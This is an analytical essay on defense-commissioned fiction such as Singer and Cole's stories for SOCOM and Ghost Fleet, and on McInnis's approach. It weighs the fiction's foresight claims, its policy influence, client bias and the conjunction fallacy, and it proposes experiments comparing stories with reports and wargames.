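The column opened with Defense One's *Mission ahead, heavens above* (2026), which Singer and Cole wrote in support of SOCOM. The story had already appeared in an anthology by Deep, Tallant and colleagues that came out of the university's partnership with Singer and Cole. In the 2030s, during a war with China, Colonel Scot Shieh leads a raid on a Chinese satellite station in Argentina while other American teams strike launch sites and ports around the world. The premise is that the Americans can cripple China in space by seizing the ground stations its satellites depend on.

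AI systems do much of the staff work. They spot enemy robots, update everyone's maps, suggest where the Rangers should take cover and pick a position for a sniper. When Chinese mortars pin the Rangers down, an AI approves the use of small exploding drones against the mortars. Shieh wants to verify the targets himself. Not long before, Chinese hackers had fooled the image-recognition system of a Marine unit in Tanzania, and a drone had struck an empty civilian bus that the system had misidentified as an armed robot.

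So he pulls up the camera footage from one of the drones and sees uniformed soldiers at the mortars. By then the drones and the mortar pits have vanished from his map, so his check could have revealed a mistake only after it was too late to prevent it. Watching the footage also distracts him from a team of Navy SEALs in French Guiana, and he notices that they have run into heavier resistance than planned only when his helmet vibrates. Later his display marks a Chinese bulldozer as friendly. He suspects another hack, but the marking is correct because the Rangers have stolen the bulldozer.

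Readers can learn more about human control of autonomous weapons from these few pages than from a rule that a person must always be "in the loop". Shieh has the authority to check, a good reason to do so, and the footage in front of him, but he still checks too late and at the expense of another team. An armed force that took the story seriously might assign the checking to an officer with no other job and require it before the drones launch. Singer and Cole recommend neither, and a hurried reader could think that Shieh did everything right.

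The rest of the story doesn't fit their own rules as well. There is friction, including the mortars and some robots hidden in trash piles, but the Americans win more or less according to plan. They fool the enemy's radar, blind its satellites with a device so secret that Shieh himself doesn't know the details, and capture the control room undamaged. Heroes in older military fiction could fare worse. In Ernest Swinton's *The Defence of Duffer's Drift* (1904), which Liptak counts among the ancestors of this work, a lieutenant dreams repeatedly of defending a river crossing, failing in different ways and learning from each mistake. Useful Fiction has also written about defeat. For the French defense ministry, it reimagined *Strange Defeat*, the historian Marc Bloch's account of how France fell to the Nazis.

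SOCOM's newest story, *Operation LOCK-IN* (Cole and Singer, 2026), published on June 3, is more ambitious. It is set around 2030, when American intelligence learns that China is about to attack an ally in the Indo-Pacific. A SEAL team swims through the harbor of Dar es Salaam and fixes a mine to a Chinese freighter carrying rare earth minerals. The mine will explode only if the ship moves. SOCOM's commander watches from Tampa as hundreds of teams carry out similar operations against targets that Chinese leaders care about, in some cases for personal reasons. The aim is to frighten those leaders out of starting the war.

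Singer (2026) said in *Envisioning the Future of SOF Warfare*, a May presentation at a special operations conference, that he and Cole built the plot from Chinese ideas about warfare, SOCOM's strengths, and new technology, including AI and increasingly autonomous robots. One of those Chinese ideas, "intelligentized" warfare, uses AI and large amounts of data to join surveillance, precision strikes and psychological operations into one system. They then looked for what China's leaders feared most and designed a mission that only SOCOM could perform.

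That last requirement guarantees that SOCOM will be the answer. The university's page says the views are the authors' own, but Singer closed his presentation by asking how SOCOM could build the doctrine, training, technology and relationships to make the operation possible. It would be more useful to ask first whether the operation would work. The mines can only deter Chinese leaders who know about them, and leaders who know can send divers to remove them or decide that the war has already begun. The mines are also very simple autonomous weapons that can't distinguish a captain sailing for China from a harbor pilot moving the ship to another berth. A competent player representing China in a wargame would probably raise these problems early.

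### The Army's science fiction prototypes

The Army Cyber Institute's science fiction prototypes are teaching tools for soldiers, mostly graphic novels. *Silent Ruin*, for example, depicts a confrontation in which a rival uses electronic and cyber attacks to cancel out NATO's advantages in conventional weapons.

*Invisible Force*, the institute's graphic novel about information warfare, is set in 2030. As Liptak recounts it, a severe drought drives refugees across a border and two African countries go to war. The United Nations sends American and French troops to secure the borders. Then a disinformation campaign depicts the Americans destroying religious sites and giving refugees tainted vaccines. Support for the mission falls in the United States, violence rises, and an information warfare specialist and her colleagues have to keep the crisis from growing.

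Comics suit this subject because disinformation works through pictures as well as words, and an artist can show the fake image and the real event on the same page instead of describing them. A young soldier might also see why shooting more accurately would not help. Major Jessica Dawson of the institute wrote in the afterword that she hoped the book would help leaders picture how complex such a fight would be and start planning for it.

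The institute sets its own subjects and teaches its own service, so its writers don't have to flatter an outside customer. But they are still part of the Army, which can more easily publish a story about a villain who spreads lies about American troops than one in which a damaging rumor turns out to be true. Soldiers may need practice with the second situation more than the first.

### How McInnis differs from Singer and Cole

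McInnis, Singer and Cole all think that officials need stories. Singer and Cole first collect facts about technology and trends, then invent characters to convey them. McInnis instead started with a person and an institution when she wrote *The Heart of War*, which doesn't center on a new weapon.

Useful Fiction usually gives clients a finished story about a problem they have chosen, and they can go on planning as usual with better material. In her *Foreign Policy* essay, McInnis makes a much larger demand, that strategists develop their own creativity and intuition. The Tampa workshop comes closer to her position because the soldiers had to do the imagining themselves.

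McInnis disagrees with Singer and Cole about method, at least implicitly, since they require endnotes and ban vaporware in their stories. Their rules seem better suited to correcting the failure of imagination, because a story built from available facts addresses it directly. McInnis's freer approach is more useful where the facts are not in dispute and officials have misunderstood themselves, as in her comparison of the war on terror to a horror film.

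*Burn-In* comes closest to McInnis's subject matter when the FBI glasses don't work properly with police equipment. Singer and Cole mention separate budgets and purchasing systems, then return to the chase. A novelist working as McInnis does would probably have started years earlier, with the official who noticed the problem, the two offices that each expected the other to pay for the fix, and the meeting at which the official decided not to raise it.

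## Whether fiction improves foresight: objections, replies and evidence

In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023), Mark Jacobsen, then a colonel at the US Air Force's Air University, reviewed three novels about a war between the United States and China. They were *Ghost Fleet*; *2034* (2021), by the retired admiral James Stavridis and the novelist Elliot Ackerman; and *White Sun War* (2023), by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan. Jacobsen values such books and sees a place for them in educating strategists. But he thinks each contains a theory of war, usually unstated, that readers should examine as critically as they would in nonfiction.

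### Whether the novels get war wrong

Jacobsen found all three books too centered on the United States. He also complained that their cyberattacks and autonomous machines work like magic. *2034* opens with hackers taking control of an American F-35 fighter in Iran, and the Chinese plan behind the crisis is global yet runs into surprisingly few problems. *White Sun War* is set in 2028, but its robots do things that Jacobsen did not expect real robots to do in the near future.

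His main objection is about strategy. In *Ghost Fleet* an invented Directorate has replaced the Chinese Communist Party, so Singer and Cole never have to work out what the party wants or what would restrain it. Trade between China and the United States hardly matters, and almost nobody worries about nuclear weapons, which would overshadow any real war. The book ends when a railgun round hits its target, as though one shot could settle the conflict. The other novelists also struggle to end their wars. Stavridis and Ackerman bring in a third country, and Ryan has the Americans reveal technology they had held back.

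Jacobsen thinks novelists can't find a convincing ending because a war between the two countries would be a catastrophe with no clear end, not because they lack imagination. If he is right, the weak endings are among the most informative parts of the books, because they reveal a problem that a cleverer plot would have hidden.

Writers in this genre usually reply, as Singer does, that they are not making predictions. Jacobsen accepts that no novelist has to get everything right, but he thinks writers who set out to influence policy owe readers more than "It's just fiction" when they get it badly wrong. Singer and Cole have not always disclaimed prediction. In 2020 they wrote that their kind of fiction can sometimes be "an act of prediction", and that its value may lie in what it prevents. A story judged that way can hardly fail, because its authors can say they foresaw the disaster if it happens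 and may have helped to stop it if it doesn't.

Cole has a more specific answer to the charge of American bias. In a 2015 interview that the Atlantic Council reposted, he said that a white paper can tell you what an adversary might do, but a novel can "put you in your adversary's boots". He and Singer did some of the work this requires, and a Q&A on the *Ghost Fleet* website lists Chinese generals among the people they interviewed. But an American officer who finishes the novel has practiced thinking like the Directorate, a government that Singer and Cole made up.

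### How the predictions have held up

In September 2025, War on the Rocks asked Singer and Cole which predictions in their novel *Ghost Fleet* had come true and which had not. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (Singer and Cole, 2025), they listed several successes: closer military ties between China and Russia, the Navy's decision to retire its railgun "too early", and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire who inserts himself into national security. They named no failed predictions, but said that for lack of room they had left out the effect of information warfare and political division on Americans in wartime.

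*Ghost Fleet* was right about the general direction of relations with China. Jacobsen points out that when the novel appeared, official American strategy still welcomed "the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China". Few officials would write that now. The novel's details have proved less accurate. By late 2026 the Communist Party still governed China, and neither China nor Russia had gone to war with the United States.

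The railgun is a strange success to claim, because the Navy gave up on it. Only readers who already believe the gun would have worked would count it as foresight. Others would probably conclude that the authors had backed a failed weapon.

*Ghost Fleet*'s predictions about robots were more accurate. Singer and Cole recall that when they wrote the novel, military planners were ignoring or glossing over increasingly autonomous drones. In 2022 two large uncrewed ships, *Nomad* and *Ranger*, joined a multinational exercise in the Pacific, and Task & Purpose reported that the Navy wanted 150 uncrewed vessels in a future fleet of 523. Ukraine, which has almost no navy, has sunk Russian warships with small uncrewed boats, though people steer most of these boats remotely.

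But some successes were likely because the authors ruled out vaporware. According to Defense One's *What Fiction Can Tell You About a Future War With China* (2015), everything in the book, from railguns to the manipulation of memories, had at least reached the prototype stage. It is harder to forecast how much such technology would matter in a war between great powers, and no such war has tested the book's forecast.

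*Burn-In* is harder to check because its predictions have no deadline. Voyles's *"Useful Fiction" Could Help Us Shape the Future* describes the novel's setting as "not-too-distant but unspecified". AI has become more capable and more common since 2020, as the novel's authors expected. However, the AI in their story is a humanoid robot partnered with an FBI agent, while most of the AI that people worked with by late 2026 was software with no body.

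A list of successes is also little evidence of foresight without a list of everything else the authors imagined. A reviewer for the CIA's journal counted nearly 400 endnotes in *Ghost Fleet*. If a novel contains 200 checkable details and each has a one-in-ten chance of coming true within a decade, the authors could expect about twenty successes without unusual insight. To show foresight, they would have to write down the whole list in advance, with dates, and do better than somebody who extended current trends.

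This dispute mostly doesn't apply to McInnis, since *The Heart of War* doesn't depend on forecasts about weapons. Jacobsen's broader warning that fiction "smuggles in assumptions" is still relevant to her, because she assumed a lot when she compared the war on terror to a horror film.

### How a vivid story changes estimates of risk

Even an accurate story can mislead a reader about how likely its events are. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how in a 1983 paper on probability judgment. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviets would invade Poland *and* the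 two superpowers would suspend relations. Everyone chose from a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The forecasters who saw only the break in relations gave it an average probability of 0.14%. Those who saw the invasion as well gave the two events together 0.47%, more than three times as much. (Both figures are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

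These estimates can't both be right. A break in relations could follow an invasion or happen without one, so if A is the invasion and B is the break:

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

The last term can't be less than zero, so A and B together can never be more probable than B alone. In 10,000 imaginary versions of 1983, the first group expected a break in about 14. The second group expected both an invasion and a break in about 47, which means at least 47 breaks. The added detail made the story more convincing, but it could not make it more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

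Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how readily an invasion would lead to a break than to judge the chance of both. They found the same pattern among 245 Canadian students. One group put the chance of a North American flood drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983 at 2.2%, while another put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

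Motives have a similar effect, which matters more for novelists. Another group of students read about Mr. P., a meek importer under police investigation, and ranked four possible conclusions of the inquiry by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The share rose to 50% when the conclusion included a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police", although he might have killed for many other reasons. Motives had the strongest effect when they were plausible but did not come to mind immediately, and novelists look for that kind of motive when writing a good plot.

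The Polish result can also be read in fiction's favor. Some forecasters in the first group may not have thought of Poland, so their 0.14% estimate of a break may have reflected a failure of imagination. Reading about an invasion would have given them a good reason to raise it. Another of the paper's results fits this reading. When forecasters considered a 30% fall in American oil consumption, adding a dramatic price rise lifted the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices. A story seems to change estimates most when it supplies a cause that readers had not considered.

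Other psychologists have questioned this whole line of research, including Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that such biases "are not biases". Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that he had misrepresented their position, and that people make large, systematic errors about frequencies as well as about the probability of single events. A planner doesn't need to settle this argument, because two groups of professionals gave incompatible numbers for the same year, and budgets based on those numbers would differ.

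If officials use a story to widen their thinking, overestimating the likelihood of its events does little harm. A staff that reads *Ghost Fleet* and adds infected microchips to its list of vulnerabilities benefits even if it thinks sabotage is five times likelier than it is, because the next step is to inspect the chips. Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible.

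Fiction can distort how the staff ranks risks. Suppose the staff can afford either to replace suspect chips or to stockpile ordinary artillery shells. Officers who have just read about sabotaged fighters will probably underrate a shell shortage because it makes a less dramatic story. They may also overrate their own plans. Tversky and Kahneman noted that scenarios favor plans that succeed through a series of likely steps, because failure can happen in many ways that each look improbable. Singer and Cole's commando stories can encourage this error because the reader follows one successful raid and never sees the many ways it could have failed.

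A staff could guard against this by splitting the story into separate events before anyone estimates its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a Chinese attack is 5%, the chance that an attack disables American satellites is 50%, and the chance that China then occupies Hawaii is 2%. The whole sequence has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. Someone who has not read the story should also estimate the probability of the outcome alone.

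Singer and Cole say that clients have used their approach to make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise", which they present as a success. But approving an investment means ranking it above others, and if a story settled the decision, somebody should check whether the evidence alone would have led to the same one.

This objection applies to McInnis at least as much as to Singer and Cole. Her case for mythos depends on stories' power over intuition, and that power also distorts estimates. Singer and Cole at least provide endnotes that show skeptical readers which details are real. McInnis wants analysis to accompany the story, which is the right remedy as long as the analysts do the ranking.

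### Who pays for the stories

Useful Fiction's clients include many organizations that use weapons and some that make them. The company lists the American armed services and intelligence agencies, NATO, allied defense ministries, large defense contractors and Fortune 500 technology firms. Singer's list of publications identifies the clients for individual stories. According to Useful Fiction, "Safe Harbor" was a 2022 piece for the Marines' special operations command, and "Point of Origin" was for the US intelligence community. By 2025 the company had worked with more than 60 partners.

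The literary scholar Anders Engberg-Pedersen calls the result the "national security novel". *The National Security Novel* (2025) traces its growth through securitization, the process by which people come to treat something as a matter of security, and concludes that this has gradually merged literature with policy and military strategy. *Task Force Talon*, a novel that Singer and Cole had just finished for the Army in 2025, shows why this is a worry. They describe it as a way to share lessons from the Army's field manual on operations. An independent novelist could decide halfway through that the manual was wrong more easily than a novelist writing for the Army could.

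Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, study "imaginaries", the visions of the world that a group shares and acts on. They want researchers to ask who made a vision influential and whose perspectives were left out. They write about scholarship on war and technology in general and don't discuss Singer and Cole, but both questions apply to commissioned fiction. They also describe how a small "vanguard" can spread its vision to a whole society. For instance, calling a weapon "disruptive" may change what armed forces do more than its abilities justify.

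In Singer and Cole's stories about war, the enemy is usually China, sometimes with Russia, and the favored technologies are drones, AI, cyber weapons and satellites. The stories give much less room to diplomacy, trade, nuclear escalation and the countries where the fighting takes place. One such country is Tanzania, whose government might well object to American divers mining a freighter in its harbor.

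Singer and Cole can fairly answer that they don't simply praise the equipment their readers use. The Small Wars Journal reviewer noticed that two expensive American programs, the F-35 and the Littoral Combat Ship, do badly in *Ghost Fleet*, where dependence on information technology becomes the country's great weakness. In 2025 Singer and Cole also compared some AI enthusiasts to the technologists of the 1990s who promised to solve every old problem of combat, a criticism that an AI contractor wouldn't pay for. But a writer can criticize the weapons and still accept the mission, and stories that question whether the United States should prepare for this war at all are much harder to find among their work for clients.

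This complaint does little to weaken McInnis's general claim, because strategists can read or write fiction that nobody has commissioned. But it does give them a reason to choose some books that no defense ministry would have commissioned.

### Whether *Ghost Fleet* changed policy

According to New Lines Magazine, the novel's authors have credited it with three government investigations into military vulnerabilities, changes to training, testimony before Congress and the name of a $3.6 billion program for uncrewed ships.

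The book reached powerful people. Jacobsen, who had no stake in its sales, reports that many commanders told their subordinates to read it and that the authors became sought-after speakers. Cole and Singer say they briefed more than 75 organizations, including the White House and the CIA. According to Discover's *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*, the book was meant from the start to reach these readers. The briefings show that officials were interested, but officials attend many briefings that don't lead to any change.

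The best story about the influence of *Ghost Fleet* comes from a meeting in the Tank, the secure room where the Joint Chiefs of Staff confer. An admiral said the book had kept him up late because one of its frightening scenariosSinvolved his own program, and an endnote showed that the problem was real. According to Cole and Singer, this eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. It is a plausible example of fiction working as it should, because the story got him to read the note. But they don't name the admiral, the program or the weakness, so an outsider can't check what happened.

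The ships are easier to trace. In 2019 the Navy planned to spend about $2.7 billion through 2024 on large uncrewed vessels for what officials called the Ghost Fleet, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy plans to build an unmanned ghost fleet*. The authors' higher figure may include other costs. NAVSEA's *New Phase of Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Begins* (2019) says the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office developed the related test program with a Navy office, and doesn't mention a novel. Tiron, in *'Ghost Fleet' Aimed at China, Russia Spooks Some in Congress*, reports that lawmakers worried about the new technology and the lack of a clear plan for using it. The Pentagon ended its test program in January 2022 and arranged to hand its four ships to the Navy, according to The War Zone's *Ghost Fleet Overlord*.

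The program was real, but the claim that its name came from the novel rests on Singer and Cole's word. They took their title from sailors' existing name for mothballed reserve ships. Even if an official did borrow the name from the novel, that official may simply have liked the book, and the Navy could have wanted uncrewed ships for its own reasons. Useful Fiction's *Proven Impact* makes the stronger claim that the program drew on the novel's insights, but doesn't say which ones.

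The rest of that page is mostly testimonials. A Lockheed Martin communications manager calls the work "Fantastic and compelling". Mark Jacobsen, a retired Air Force colonel and apparently the reviewer, says that stories which work emotionally as well as intellectually are more compelling than facts alone. He can believe that and still think *Ghost Fleet* is poor strategy. Clients' praise is decent evidence that they enjoyed a workshop and found the stories persuasive, but it doesn't show that they planned better afterwards.

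The influence of *Ghost Fleet* is also hard to separate from other events at the time. Jacobsen thinks the novel's greatest contribution may have been to popularize the idea that a war with China was possible. He adds that people in Washington were already pushing to shift American forces toward the Pacific. The novel may have helped them, or they may have recommended it because it supported their position.

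### Testing fiction against the alternatives

Cole and Singer cite research suggesting that invented experiences can influence policymakers at least as much as academic sources. They also quote the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who wrote that *Ghost Fleet* "may be more effective at converting readers" than conventional arguments. But a story can convert readers to a mistaken view, so converting them is not evidence of better foresight. Cole and Singer cite no controlled comparison of fiction with a report, scenario or wargame on the same problem.

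Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. A staff college could divide 200 officers at random into four groups and give them all the same facts about, say, a blockade of Taiwan. One group would read a story, another a report and another a one-page scenario, and the last would play a wargame. Each group would get the same amount of time. The officers would then list ways the current plan might fail, and judges who didn't know which group each officer was in would score the lists for relevant problems the planners had missed.

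The officers would also estimate the probability that particular events would happen within the next two years. Researchers could score each estimate by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. An officer who gave an event an 80% chance would score 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Going by Tversky and Kahneman's results, the officers who read the story might well produce the best lists but the least accurate probabilities.

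Testing McInnis's claim would require a longer trial, because she wants strategists to develop creative habits, not just read a story before a meeting. The college could have some officers spend a year writing fiction and others spend it studying extra history or statistics, then compare how the groups handle an unfamiliar crisis. History would be the more demanding comparison, since it also offers people, motives and surprises, and its events actually happened.
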